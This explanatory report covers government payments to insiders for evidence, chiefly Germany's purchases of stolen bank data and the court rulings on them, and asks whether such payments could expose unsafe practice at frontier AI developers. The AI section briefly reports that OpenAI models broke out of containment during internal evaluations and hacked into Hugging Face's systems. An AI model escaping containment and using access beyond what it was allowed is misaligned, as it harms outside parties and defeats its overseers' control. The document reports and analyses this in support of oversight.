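# Paying Insiders for Leaked Evidence, from Stolen Bank Data to Unsafe AI Practice

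## Ways of paying insiders, and why the question arises for AI

Some wrongdoing is almost invisible from outside an organisation, so governments sometimes pay people who can see it to report it. These people are mostly insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors and others with access to non-public information. A whistleblower is an insider or close observer who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Most of the experience with paying whistleblowers comes from tax and finance. The question of whether to pay them now also arises about frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

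Governments pay in different ways. In February 2010, the finance ministry of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid €2.5 million for a CD with the tax details of Credit Suisse clients, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss awarded stolen tax CD payment*. An Austrian man had obtained the data with help from a bank employee. The price was fixed and did not depend on how much the clients turned out to owe.

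The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, pays whistleblowers on different terms. Its largest award, announced in May 2023, was nearly $279 million (SEC, 2023). The SEC did not name the case, but Insurance Journal's *Tipster On Ericsson Won SEC's Largest Ever $279M Whistleblower Award* (2023), relaying a Wall Street Journal report with unnamed sources, linked the award to a bribery case that the telecoms company Ericsson settled for $1.1 billion in 2019. If that is right, the award equalled about a quarter of the settlement and came more than three years after it, and even longer after the tip.

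### Purchase, award, bounty, protection

The German payment was a purchase, in which a government and a seller agree on a price for records, often ones taken unlawfully. The American payment was an award, which a statute or published rule promises to any whistleblower whose report leads to a penalty. The award is usually a percentage of the money the authority collects from the wrongdoer. The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and only for original information, which the agency did not already have and which comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis.

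A bounty is a payment offered in advance to anyone who proves a specified violation. AI companies already run something similar for software flaws. According to Arab48's *مخاوف من الوصول إلى معلومات حساسة داخل "أوبن إيه آي"* (2026), OpenAI offers independent researchers a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in its main products. An exceptional flaw can earn up to $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses. The parallel is loose, because a flaw is not a violation and the company is paying for bad news about itself. But as with a bounty, anyone can read the amounts before starting to look, and the finder has to demonstrate the problem. OpenAI pays extra for a report that explains how to reproduce it.

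Protection means legal rules against punishing a whistleblower, with no reward for the report. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the usual remedy: an employee who suffers retaliation can sue or complain to an agency, and may get compensation or the old job back. At best, this restores what the employee lost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also notes that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees, while private companies build most of the models in question.

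| | Who sets the price | When the money comes | May the records be stolen? | Does payment need a proven violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Government and seller, by bargaining | At or near delivery | Yes, and they often are | No |
| Award | A rule sets the range and the authority picks the figure | After the authority collects the penalty | The award is for information, and rules may exclude some of it by its origin | Yes, or at least a settlement that brings in money |
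| Bounty | Whoever makes the offer, in advance | Once the claimant has proved the violation | Depends on the terms of the offer | Yes, and the claimant has to prove it |
| Protection | Nobody; a court or agency may set compensation | After retaliation and a successful claim | Some laws give immunity for confidential disclosure to officials | Often not; a reasonable belief can be enough |

The SEC staff's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) excludes, for example, information under attorney–client privilege from the definition of original information. Since 2016, the American Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither arrangement resembles a state bargaining over a stolen disc. The SEC does not allow such bargaining, and it warns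 applicants that nobody may promise an award or its amount outside the published rules.

The timing of payment also determines who bears the risk. A government that buys a disc pays the seller before it knows how much tax the people named on it owe, and may find that they owe very little. With an award, the whistleblower bears the risk. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who helped staff understand complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved staff significant time, but received no money because the agency had not collected any by the time of its final order.

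In October 2026, the US Department of Justice launched a programme that pays $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about health-care and benefits fraud once prosecutors unseal criminal charges, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026). As with an award, published terms set the range, but payment does not depend on a conviction or on any money being recovered. Other federal programmes generally pay only after a case is over, often years later, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026). The new programme's payments are much smaller, but faster and more certain.

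### When money alone makes reporting worthwhile

Suppose an insider cares only about money. Let p be the chance that the authority ends up collecting a penalty, s the insider's share, F the penalty, and C the personal cost of reporting, which includes lost pay, legal fees and a damaged career. Reporting is then worthwhile when

p × s × F > C

In a hypothetical case, an engineer thinks a report has a 30 per cent chance of producing a $10 million penalty, and the law promises 20 per cent of any penalty, here $2 million. The expected award is 0.3 × $2 million = $600,000. If reporting would cost the engineer $500,000, the expected net gain is $100,000. The engineer would break even at a 25 per cent chance of success, which is $500,000 divided by $2 million.

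That average leaves out risk and delay. Seven times out of ten the engineer gets nothing and is $500,000 worse off, which would deter most people with a mortgage. The engineer also bears the costs before any award arrives. If the award takes four years and the engineer discounts future money at 5 per cent a year, $600,000 is worth about $494,000 today, which is less than the $500,000 cost of reporting. Before late 2019, SEC tipsters did wait nearly four years on average for a decision on their award, even after their information had led to fines or settlements. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022) reported that the average had since fallen but was still more than a year.

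C also depends partly on p. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) sets out a game-theory model of whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service. In it, whistleblowers gain a benefit B only if the body judging the report validates it. They suffer a loss c either way, and a further punishment P if the body does not validate the report. If p is the chance of validation, reporting beats silence when pB > c + (1 − p)P. If the award s × F replaces B, the right-hand side is C, which shrinks as p rises. An agency that handles good tips competently therefore makes an award more likely and punishment less likely.

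Each form of payment changes a different part of the calculation. An award supplies s × F, and protection lowers C. A purchase replaces the whole left-hand side with a guaranteed sum. A bounty replaces s × F with a figure known in advance, but the claimant still has to worry about proof. Beri and Baker (2026) explain in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that s must also be limited so that the award stays below the penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the larger award and split the difference.

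Their case studies also give some idea of C. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent saw their careers harmed (the ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear). Beri and Baker drew the thirty cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so these are not rates for whistleblowers in general. They expect C to be especially high in AI, where pay is very good and the industry is small enough for a whistleblower's reputation to follow them to other employers. Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity just by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

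People do report at a loss. In Beri and Baker's sample of thirty whistleblowers, at least 87 per cent seem to have had a moral motive, usually alongside others, and only four used a legal process that could have paid them. So the inequality identifies the cases where money alone would be enough, but it poorly predicts who will speak, particularly if an offer of money weakens the moral motive, an effect economists call crowding out.

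### What frontier developers know and regulators do not

In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how adequate the safeguards are and how serious the risks are, but have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments. The signatories had an interest in saying this, since they were asking for more freedom to speak, but later legal research supports much of what they wrote.

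*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how European and American rules treat models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders can learn about a released model from users' complaints and researchers' tests. They have no such evidence about an unreleased one, so regulators cannot reliably discover for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Some are "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, and a company may also let an internal system run code or launch the training of other models.

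The gap also includes test results. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of risk and to report serious incidents within 15 days. They do not have to hand over the underlying evaluation data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for checking the summaries independently. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins.

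Security failures can stay hidden inside a company for years. OpenAI employees warned managers before the launch of ChatGPT that too many people could reach sensitive technical information, according to five people whose accounts Arab48 relayed in November 2026. OpenAI replied that it has since strengthened its defences and keeps its most sensitive work separate. Outsiders can do little to check either account. One failure came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported. A similar breakout confined to OpenAI's own machines would have had no outside victim, so news of it would have depended on OpenAI or its staff.

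The gap is narrower than it was in 2024, at least in the United States. According to press reports summarised in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 over cyber risks, and the government began approving access customer by customer. So officials do learn about some models before the public can use them. But this check came at the point of release and did not cover what a company does with a model before asking to release it.

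### Dangers that break no law

An insider may know about a serious danger and still have no violation to report. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own safety tests show that the model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Unless a law or regulation forbids the release, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect an employee who warns the government, because it covers only reports of violations. SB 53 has since extended protection to some warnings about AI risk. A federal bill would go further and cover failures to respond to specific dangers to public safety, but it was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

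The problem is worse for awards. Without a violation there is no penalty, so F is zero and even a 30 per cent share of it is zero. Protection is easier to extend because lawmakers can apply it to reports of a danger, even without a violation. Illinois already protects employees who report in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A purchase needs no violation either, though officials would have to decide what a warning is worth before they know whether it is true. Lawmakers could instead create the violation first, by requiring developers to report incidents and describe their risks truthfully. Concealment would then be an offence that could lead to a penalty, and then an award. Such a law would cover a company that hid its biological-weapon results, but not one that disclosed them and released the model anyway.

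### Whether paying is right, and whether it works

People who argue about paying insiders are often answering different questions. When North Rhine-Westphalia was buying its disc, Chancellor Angela Merkel thought that recovering millions in unpaid tax outweighed the moral dilemma of paying for stolen information, according to the German broadcaster DW. Her argument works only if the disc brings in money. The Swiss Federal Court later awarded most of the payment to the Swiss authorities, reasoning that criminal behaviour could not be rewarded, an objection that does not depend on how much tax Germany recovered.

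Hanno Kube, a professor of tax law at Mainz, acknowledged in DW's *Right or wrong?* that the money was supposedly well spent in the very short term, but still called the purchases "hardly legally defensible". Germany's tax offices had by then received about 25,000 voluntary disclosures (taxpayers' own confessions of unpaid tax) in 2010, compared with some 2,000 in previous years. Such figures could persuade someone who shares Merkel's reasoning, but they do not address Kube's worry about a state that keeps involving itself in dealings with a criminal background.

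It is also harder to tell whether paying insiders works in AI safety than in tax enforcement. A tax office can add up the money it recovers, but a safety regulator would be trying to prevent accidents and could not know how much harm would otherwise have followed. It could at most count proxies such as confirmed reports or postponed releases.

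## Germany's purchase of Liechtenstein bank data and the court rulings

Germany had paid for bank data before North Rhine-Westphalia bought its disc in 2010. In 2006 the country's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), bought customer records taken from LGT Bank in Liechtenstein. Two of the three main court rulings on bought tax data concern that purchase. Two economists also used it to measure how a leak of bank data affects tax evaders and their banks.

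### From the bank's computers to a police raid

Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT, copied the records in 2002, according to press accounts summarised in *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2017). After leaving the bank, he approached the BND in 2006 and eventually sold it a disc of data on the bank's German customers for around €4.2 million. Der Spiegel reported on 16 February 2008 that the price was €5 million. The disc covered 800 people, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *K.S. and M.S. v. Germany* (2016). At the lower price, Germany paid about €5,250 per person, before tax investigators had opened their cases.

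The BND handed the data to the investigators, who worked in secret for months. The public found out on 14 February 2008, when police raided the Cologne villa of Klaus Zumwinkel, chief executive of Deutsche Post, and detained him on charges of tax evasion. Television crews, apparently tipped off, filmed him leaving with the prosecutor. About a year later a court convicted him and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The press soon reported hundreds of other German suspects, and tax authorities in several other countries also received Kieber's records.

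Many people welcomed the case as a victory over white-collar crime. But *Walking a Fine Line*, an article on the German purchases, also records early criticism of the investigators for relying on data stolen from the bank.

On this account, Kieber had the records for four years before he offered them to Germany, so the BND did not prompt the theft. He may have hoped from the start to sell them. But the order of events mattered in court, because the judges' tolerance depended on the thief having acted on his own.

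### The search of one couple's home

The data led investigators to a married couple, whom the Strasbourg judgment calls K.S. and M.S. On 10 April 2008 a court in Bochum issued a warrant to search their home. The court suspected them of hiding about €50,000 of interest a year through a foundation and a company with money at LGT, thereby evading roughly €100,000 of tax between 2002 and 2006. Investigators searched the home that September and took an envelope of bank papers and five computer files.

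The couple argued that the warrant was unlawful because the stolen data was the only reason to suspect them. They said that buying it was itself a crime under German trade secrets law, and that the BND had no authority to collect tax data or pass it to prosecutors. They also said that Germany had bypassed the treaties under which European states ask each other for evidence. The prosecutors replied that paying for information was not new in criminal procedure, since the authorities already offered rewards to witnesses and informants. That is true, but a reward for a witness usually buys an account of what the witness saw, whereas the couple objected to payment for files that the seller had no right to take.

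Bochum's courts mattered more than local courts usually do because they handled all the Liechtenstein cases and no ordinary appeal was available against the regional court's decisions. A 2010 research note by the Bundestag, the German parliament, explained that Bochum handled all the cases because they were connected. In August 2009 the regional court upheld the warrant. It assumed, for the sake of argument, that German officials had committed crimes by buying the disc, but held that the public interest in prosecution still took priority. The court reasoned that a third party had stolen the data, that the theft had mainly injured the bank, and that the records concerned the couple's business affairs. It also doubted that Germany had broken the treaties, and said that they gave suspects no personal rights in any case.

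### What the Federal Constitutional Court allowed

The couple then complained to Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), which rejected the complaint on 9 November 2010 (*BVerfG 2 BvR 2101/09*).

It started from the position that the German constitution contains no general rule against using unlawfully obtained evidence. Criminal courts have a duty to establish the truth, so they exclude evidence only as an exception, when a statute explicitly requires it or there is an overriding reason in the particular case. The rules on gathering evidence bind only the state. Courts can therefore generally use evidence that a private person obtained by committing a crime, and they do not have to treat the informant's crimes as a reason to exclude it.

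The court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law by buying the disc. It accepted the regional court's method of assuming that they had and weighing the breach against the interest in prosecution. The breach carried less weight because bank records lie outside the innermost core of private life, from which German law absolutely bars evidence. It also carried less weight because the data had served only to justify a search, so any fault in the purchase affected the case indirectly.

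Under the ruling, courts must still exclude evidence at least where officials commit serious, deliberate or arbitrary breaches of procedure and disregard constitutional safeguards in a planned or systematic way. The Federal Constitutional Court saw no sign of this in the LGT case, because the lower courts had found that neither the BND nor the prosecutors had caused anyone to collect the data, and that the informant had come forward on his own initiative.

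Nobody really tested that finding. The husband asked to see the record of the informant's interview, but the prosecutors said they did not have it. The couple did not then ask the lower courts to investigate how the BND had got the disc. The constitutional judges therefore held that the couple could not raise the point later, and relied on the facts as the lower courts had found them. A state that encouraged a theft would in principle risk losing the use of the evidence, but an intelligence service would hold the proof, and a defendant would have to know enough to demand it at the right moment.

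The lower court's idea of a passive buyer is also questionable. The Bochum District Court held that the BND had merely accepted what someone offered it, and that paying him did not change this. In a later quarrel over German purchases, Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, then the Swiss finance minister, said that buying something "is always active", as Wurz reported in *Ministers At Odds Over Tax Accord “Loophole”*. The court's view has some merit because Kieber did not need German encouragement to copy files in 2002, but so does hers, because a bank employee who read about his €4.2 million in 2008 may well have felt encouraged.

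The court also left open whether the state could use bought data to convict someone. It ruled only on the search, and noted that evidence a trial court must exclude may sometimes still support an investigation. German prosecutors did use information from the LGT data in criminal trials, but the couple's own trial did not settle whether the constitution allows this. In August 2012 a court in Nuremberg acquitted the couple because the prosecution had not proved that the foundation's capital had earned any interest.

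### When private theft becomes the state's act

By 2012 several German states had bought discs of their own, and it was getting harder to claim that officials had no part in the thefts. The Constitutional Court of Rhineland-Palatinate (Verfassungsgerichtshof Rheinland-Pfalz) took up this problem in *VGH B 26/13* (2014), the case of a man whom investigators suspected of evading about €60,000 in tax. He had accounts holding about €718,000 at the end of 2005, and his name was in a data package that the state had bought in 2012. He said the state paid €4 million for it.

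He conceded that Rhineland-Palatinate had not hired the thief. But he argued that the purchases had become routine and the state paid millions, so it was in effect motivating bank staff to steal, and judges should treat the theft as the state's own act. The state government answered that there had been only nine such purchases in all of Germany, one of them in Rhineland-Palatinate, and that no seller could be sure of finding a buyer. The chief prosecutor in Koblenz added that thieves could make money from stolen data in other ways, such as blackmailing the bank or its customers, which some had apparently tried.

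The prosecutor's reply shows only that some thefts would happen without government money. An extra buyer still makes stealing more attractive, especially one that does not threaten its supplier with violence or exposure.

On 24 February 2014 the court upheld the search. The seller had decided for himself whether, when and how to take the data, and had then approached the finance ministry unprompted. The judges contrasted this with cases in which police plant a prisoner in a cell to draw out a suspect. They accepted that earlier purchases might have created some incentive, but found it not yet strong enough to treat the seller as acting for the state, because there had been few purchases by 2012 and payment was not automatic.

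The court said a theft might in future count as the state's own act if officials became more involved in obtaining the data or deliberately cooperated more closely with informants. A considerable rise in purchases could also matter. Judges should look at how often and at what intervals serious offers had led to a purchase, how many offers the authorities had turned down, and whether they had dealt with the same people before. Under this test, a theft is less likely to be attributed to a state that refuses many discs than to one that buys whatever it can get. The court did not say how many purchases would be too many, so officials have little guidance on when to stop.

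The ruling did require a judge considering a warrant application to find out how the state obtained the evidence if there are tangible signs that someone acquired it unlawfully. Prosecutors should supply the facts unprompted. The Koblenz courts had known just enough in this case. In future, judges could not simply cite a ruling from several years earlier on a similar-looking case, because the frequency of purchases might have changed since then. This partly fixes a weakness in the LGT proceedings, where it was left to the defendants to ask.

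The judges also warned that an official who believes a purchase is illegal may not go ahead merely because the evidence will probably be usable anyway. If authorities knowingly broke the rules as a regular practice, there would be a very strong case for excluding the evidence they obtained.

The Rhineland-Palatinate court did not need to apply that warning, because the Koblenz judges, unlike those in Bochum, had found that the officials committed no crime. Some legal scholars disagreed, arguing that paying the seller helped him profit from his offence or made the officials accomplices in betraying trade secrets. Others replied that handing over a copy does not protect a seller who keeps one himself, or that a bank has no legitimate interest in keeping its customers' tax crimes secret. The constitutional judges said only that the Koblenz view was defensible.

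Two points in the ruling favour anyone who wants to pay for information. Paying the informant does not worsen the intrusion into the taxpayer's privacy, and it makes no difference to the evidence whether the informant acted from a sense of justice or for baser reasons.

### The 2015 offence of handling stolen data

The court had said that its warnings applied at least as long as parliament had not expressly approved such purchases and officials were working on an unclear legal basis.

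In 2015 parliament made handling stolen data an offence. Section 202d of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who acquires or passes on non-public data that someone else obtained unlawfully, if they do so to enrich themselves or another person or to harm someone. The section exempts officials who obtain data solely for use in tax, criminal or regulatory proceedings, which covers a tax investigator who buys a disc for that use.

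It is less clear whether this amounts to the approval that the Rhineland-Palatinate judges had in mind. Exempting officials from one crime makes it harder to call them criminals for buying a disc, but it does not expressly give them a power to buy one. It also does not address whether a steady stream of payments makes the state responsible for the thefts, so a defendant could still argue that it does.

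### The ruling from Strasbourg

K.S. and M.S. took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life and the home. On 6 October 2016 the seven judges unanimously found no violation.

Like the German courts, the judges assumed that the BND might have obtained the disc unlawfully. They then asked whether the search was proportionate. Tax evasion of about €100,000 was a serious offence, and the disc was the only evidence that the couple might have committed it. The warrant named specific papers and years. Any crime officials had committed in buying the data did not breach any of the Convention's core rights, and the couple had to give the tax office this kind of information anyway.

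The European Court of Human Rights also gave "particular weight" to the fact that German authorities had bought few, if any, other such data sets when the Bochum court issued its warrant in 2008. They could not have been exploiting settled case law allowing the use of unlawfully obtained tax data, because none yet existed. Nothing suggested that they were deliberately and systematically breaking the law to catch tax evaders.

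This makes the judgment a poor guide to later purchases. A state that bought a disc in 2012 knew that the Federal Constitutional Court had let stand a search based on the first disc. The judges did not say that they would decide such a case differently, but it would lack the fact that weighed most for Germany in 2016. The judgment therefore fits the Rhineland-Palatinate ruling quite well, since both courts tolerated a purchase partly because purchases were still rare.

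One of the judges, Faris Vehabović, voted with the others "albeit with some hesitation". He thought the judgment should have considered whether anybody, even with a lawyer's help, could foresee a search of their home based on bank records that a third party had stolen. He also considered German law unusual because, by his account, most European legal systems follow the principle of the fruit of the poisonous tree, which bars courts from relying on evidence that derives from an unlawful act. He thought the Strasbourg court should mainly have deferred to Germany's courts on a question of German law. If he is right about the other countries, a government elsewhere could buy the same kind of disc and find that its prosecutors could not use it.

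The couple also complained that the authorities had refused them access to records of the BND's role, and said there were many signs that the BND had incited Kieber. The court dismissed this part of the application in a few lines. After eight years of litigation, no court had independently examined how the BND had come to buy the disc.

### What the leak did to deposits and bank shares

The courts treated the purchase as a way to catch the people on the disc. It may also have frightened others, and Johannesen and Stolper set out to measure this effect. They treat the LGT affair as the first leak of customer data from a bank in a tax haven. If evaders had previously ignored the risk that an insider would talk, the news of February 2008 should have made secret accounts less attractive.

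Their first test uses quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics on deposits that foreigners hold in international banking centres. They compared 15 havens, which generally did not help foreign tax offices with ordinary evasion cases, with 23 other centres that did. To put large and small centres on the same scale, they set each one's deposits at the end of 2007 to 100:

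deposit index = 100 × deposits in a given quarter ÷ deposits at the end of 2007

If the index then rises to 110 in the other centres and stays at 100 in the havens, the havens have lost 10 points relative to the rest. The comparison assumes that, without the leak, both groups would have kept moving together, as they had for the two years before.

In the first quarter of 2008, deposits in the average haven almost stopped growing while deposits elsewhere continued to rise quickly, leaving the havens more than 10 points behind. The paper calls this a flight of deposits, which is a little stronger than its figures support, because deposits in the average haven did not collapse.

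It is fairly likely that the leak caused much of the gap. The financial crisis is the obvious alternative explanation, but deposits that banks hold with other banks, which should have little to do with tax evasion, did not diverge between the two groups that quarter. The leak also came about six months before the American government began its case against the Swiss bank UBS, and more than a year before the G20 countries pressed the havens to share information. The missing money was not necessarily declared to the tax authorities, however. Deposits make up only about a quarter of the financial wealth managed in havens, and worried customers could have moved their money into shares or bonds instead.

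The second test uses daily share prices. It covers banks that the United States later investigated for helping Americans evade tax, or that admitted to such conduct under a settlement programme. The sample is 46 listed banks in the paper's introduction, but 38 for the LGT leak in its methods section. For each bank, the economists estimated an abnormal return, the difference between the actual change in its share price and the change normally expected.

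| Banks | Abnormal return over two days | Abnormal return over four days |
|---|---|---|
| All banks in the sample, counted equally | −1.1% | −2.2% |
| All banks in the sample, weighted by market value | −2.1% | −3% |
| Banks that US prosecutors investigated | – | −6.1% |
| Banks that came forward under the US programme | – | −1.2% |

The total loss of market value was around $27 billion. American penalties against these and other Swiss banks had reached about $5.65 billion by the time of the working paper, so investors were probably worried about more than fines. The economists think investors expected the banks to lose business from tax evaders. Swiss banks with no known links to evasion showed no abnormal loss.

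Bad news about large international banks during a financial crisis could also have produced the pattern in that last comparison in the same week, because the unaffected banks were smaller and, as Johannesen and Stolper themselves presume, served mostly domestic customers. In the abstract of the version they published in 2021, they still report that the most heavily involved banks lost the most, but they no longer mention a zero effect for the others. The deposit figures seem to be better evidence, although they are much less frequent.

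Later leaks had less effect. The economists searched the front pages of the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung from January 2008 to October 2016 and found 12 further cases of newly leaked or newly circulated customer data, including lists from HSBC's Swiss bank and the Panama Papers. In the quarters when these cases occurred, deposits in havens fell by about 2.5 index points relative to other centres, compared with about 12 points for the LGT leak in the same model. Share prices barely responded. The first leak probably had a larger effect because evaders learned from it in 2008 that an insider could expose them, and they learned less from later cases. Greater publicity probably does not explain the difference, because internet searches for terms such as "tax evasion" and "data leak" were no more common around the first leak than around the later ones.

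The economists measured the effect of leaks, whether or not anybody had paid for them. They cannot tell whether Kieber would have handed over the records for less than €4.2 million, or for nothing, which a government deciding whether to pay would want to know. Their results suggest that the first purchase frightened evaders far more than another would have. Judges also found the first purchase the easiest to excuse.

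## The German states that bought Swiss bank data and the state that refused

Germany's foreign intelligence service bought the Liechtenstein records, but from 2010 the German states did most of the buying. The federal government told parliament in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Kenntnis der Bundesregierung über den Ankauf von Steuerdaten-CDs* (2013) that the states decided whether to buy. The Federal Central Tax Office passed any offer made to the federal authorities to a state. It also asked the states to report their own offers so that it could spot data offered twice. North Rhine-Westphalia bought more discs than any other state. Baden-Württemberg, on the Swiss border, refused to buy one in February 2010 but used the data after others had paid for it.

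### What the governments bought

North Rhine-Westphalia does not confirm what it paid for individual discs. Its government argued in Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Effekte des Ankaufs und der Verwertung von Steuer-CDs* (2012) that such details could help identify the sellers. The federal government shared some of the costs but would not say how much, because Switzerland had asked for legal assistance that would include freezing the money. The prices below therefore come from press reports.

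Bethmann and Kvasnicka (2026) collected most of the dates and bank names from news reports for *International tax evasion, state purchases of confidential bank data and voluntary disclosures*. The €185,000 disc appears in Noelle (2010), *Germany Buys CD With Data on 20,000 Swiss Account Holders*. The first Julius Bär disc appears in Swissinfo's *Germans buy another round of stolen bank data*, and the Coutts disc appears in The Local's *Minister condemns buying tax evader CDs*. A member of the Bavarian parliament cited the Rhineland-Palatinate figures in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Ankauf einer CD mit steuerrelevanten Daten durch Rheinland-Pfalz* (2013). Business Recorder relayed a report of the last purchase listed.

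| News of the purchase | Buyer | Bank | Reported price | Reported contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | North Rhine-Westphalia | Credit Suisse | €2.5 million | 1,000 to 1,500 clients |
| June 2010 | Federal government and Lower Saxony | Not named | €185,000 | 20,000 data sets |
| October 2010 | North Rhine-Westphalia | Julius Bär | About €1.5 million | 200 data sets |
| October 2011 | North Rhine-Westphalia | Not named (Luxembourg data) | Unknown | Unknown |
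| July 2012 | North Rhine-Westphalia | Coutts | €3.5 million | About 1,000 clients |
| August 2012 | North Rhine-Westphalia | UBS and an unknown bank | Unknown | Unknown |
| August 2012 | North Rhine-Westphalia | Julius Bär | Unknown | Unknown |
| April 2013 | Rhineland-Palatinate | Probably Credit Suisse, Clariden Leu and Neue Aargauer Bank | €4.41 million | 40,000 data sets |
| January 2014 | North Rhine-Westphalia | Leumi | Unknown | Unknown |
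| December 2014 | North Rhine-Westphalia | Not named | Unknown | Several thousand clients |

The price depended little on the number of records. The federal government and Lower Saxony paid about €9 per data set, while North Rhine-Westphalia paid about €7,500 for each one on the first Julius Bär disc. Buyers presumably paid according to how much tax they expected to collect. Officials expected the €185,000 disc to bring in tens of millions of euros, while one newspaper estimate for the Credit Suisse disc exceeded €1 billion.

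North Rhine-Westphalia's government reported in *Ankauf rechtswidrig erworbener Daten durch die Landesregierung („Steuer-CDs“)* (Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2017) that the state had bought eleven discs by September 2017 for a net €19.4 million. The net figure probably subtracts contributions from other governments, in which case the sellers received more. Schleswig-Holstein, for instance, bought no such data but helped pay for every purchase by another state, according to the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag. In December 2025 North Rhine-Westphalia announced that it had acquired more data on offshore investments, in places including Singapore and Cyprus, according to the accountancy firm PwC.

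### Counting clients and confessions

Press reports disagree about how many clients were on the Credit Suisse disc. DW's *German state buys Swiss bank data in tax evasion crackdown* (2010) gives 1,500, a figure from a magazine report published while officials were still negotiating the purchase. Noelle gives 1,100, roughly the number of cases that Düsseldorf prosecutors opened that March, according to Swissinfo's *Another tax CD causes controversy in Germany*. Two years later, Swissinfo's *Swiss target German tax officials* put the number of clients at around 1,000. The disc may well have held data on 1,500 clients and led to about 1,100 investigations, though the state has never confirmed this.

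One client can have several accounts, and probably several data sets, so the number of data sets can also exceed the number of people. The federal finance ministry told Noelle that its disc held 20,000 data sets, which Swissinfo reported as data on more than 20,000 suspected evaders. After years of analysis, North Rhine-Westphalia had found the names of only 3,989 of its own residents across its eleven discs.

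The counts of confessions (voluntary disclosures) look even more contradictory, but they mostly cover different places, dates and kinds of confession.

| Confessions | Counted up to | Area | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,302 | 25 February 2010 | Baden-Württemberg | Swiss holdings, since 5 February |
| About 5,900 | Late February 2010 | Germany | Tax evasion, since news of the offer |
| 6,732 | 6 September 2012 | North Rhine-Westphalia | Links to Swiss banks, since February 2010 |
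| 22,816 | 7 April 2016 | North Rhine-Westphalia | Links to Switzerland, since spring 2010 |
| About 120,000 | April 2016 | Germany | All kinds, since spring 2010 |

The Baden-Württemberg figure comes from Swissinfo's *Germans buy CD of tax cheater data*, and the figure of 5,900 comes from a tax officials' union that DW quoted. North Rhine-Westphalia reported the 2012 count to its parliament and published the last two figures in its *Faktenblatt zur PK „Internationale Aktivitäten der NRW-Steuerfahndung“* (2016).

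Few of the people who confessed can have been named on a disc. A confession brings immunity only if the authorities have not yet discovered the offence, so the state government said in 2012 that hardly anyone named on a disc, if anyone, had confessed. It later qualified this, telling the Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen that some had confessed before the state bought the data or soon afterwards, but that few could still gain immunity by confessing once an investigation was well advanced. Even if all 3,989 residents named on the discs had confessed, more than 18,000 confessions would have come from people whose names the state had not bought.

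### Why Baden-Württemberg refused

Baden-Württemberg received an offer of a different disc while North Rhine-Westphalia was negotiating for the Credit Suisse data. Baden-Württemberg's government was a coalition of Merkel's Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and the smaller, pro-business Free Democratic Party (FDP). On 26 February 2010, the day North Rhine-Westphalia received its disc, Baden-Württemberg announced that it would not buy the one it had been offered and would leave the decision to the federal government.

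According to Swissinfo, the government gave in to pressure from the FDP and argued that officials who handled the data might face prosecution. Ulrich Goll, the state's FDP justice minister, also objected to the deal itself. *Schwarz-gelb und Steuerbetrüger* (2010), a collection of quotations published by his political opponents in the BayernSPD, quotes him as refusing to do business with crooks just to get at the cash.

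The legal worry was reasonable in February 2010, because no high court had yet considered such a purchase and the criminal code would not include an exemption for officials for more than five years. The criminal lawyer Paeffgen noted in *Steuer-CD und Rechtsstaat* (2010) that German criminal law could apply to the Credit Suisse deal because the seller had probably handed over the files in Wuppertal, in North Rhine-Westphalia. A legal monograph, *Steuer-CDs* (2016), later concluded that officials who bought such data had committed an offence without justification. Other lawyers disagreed, and North Rhine-Westphalia's officials evidently accepted the risk.

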